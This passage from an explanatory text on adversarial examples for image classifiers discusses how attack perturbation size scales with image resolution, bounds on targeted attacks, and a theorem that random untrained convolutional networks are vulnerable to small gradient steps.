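As resolution rose, the change required for an attack fell by a factor of 6 to 23 per pixel value, but its total length increased. The study's conclusion that attacks become easier at higher resolution therefore holds only when the change is measured per pixel value.

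These measurements concern particular networks, and the study did not determine what caused the trend. An argument by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the trend isn't a limit on all classifiers. A classifier can first shrink a large image by averaging blocks of pixels, which never increases the mean squared size of a perturbation. A 64 × 64 network that does this should therefore be about as robust per value on 256 × 256 images as on 64 × 64 ones. The best 256 × 256 networks were much less robust than that, so the way they use fine detail probably makes them more fragile than necessary.

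The study's theorem about targeted attacks applies to all classifiers, under assumptions like those of Shafahi and colleagues. If each of ten labels covers a tenth of the cube, an adversary who wants a particular wrong label needs at most about 0.86 of extra Euclidean length, in any number of dimensions.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026) studied convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with random, untrained weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. They proved that for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of bounded length changes the predicted class with a probability of at least 95% over the random weights. If most of the input's n values aren't close to zero, the step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√n times a constant that depends on the network.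 For n = 3,072, ‖x‖/√n is about 2% of the input's norm, ‖x‖.

The output of such a network is usually moderate in size, and its slope is large enough and changes little enough nearby for a short step to change the output's sign. The proof makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, so these networks can have adversarial examples even where widely separated classes allow a robust classifier. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, but it implies that training has to remove a weakness present from the start.
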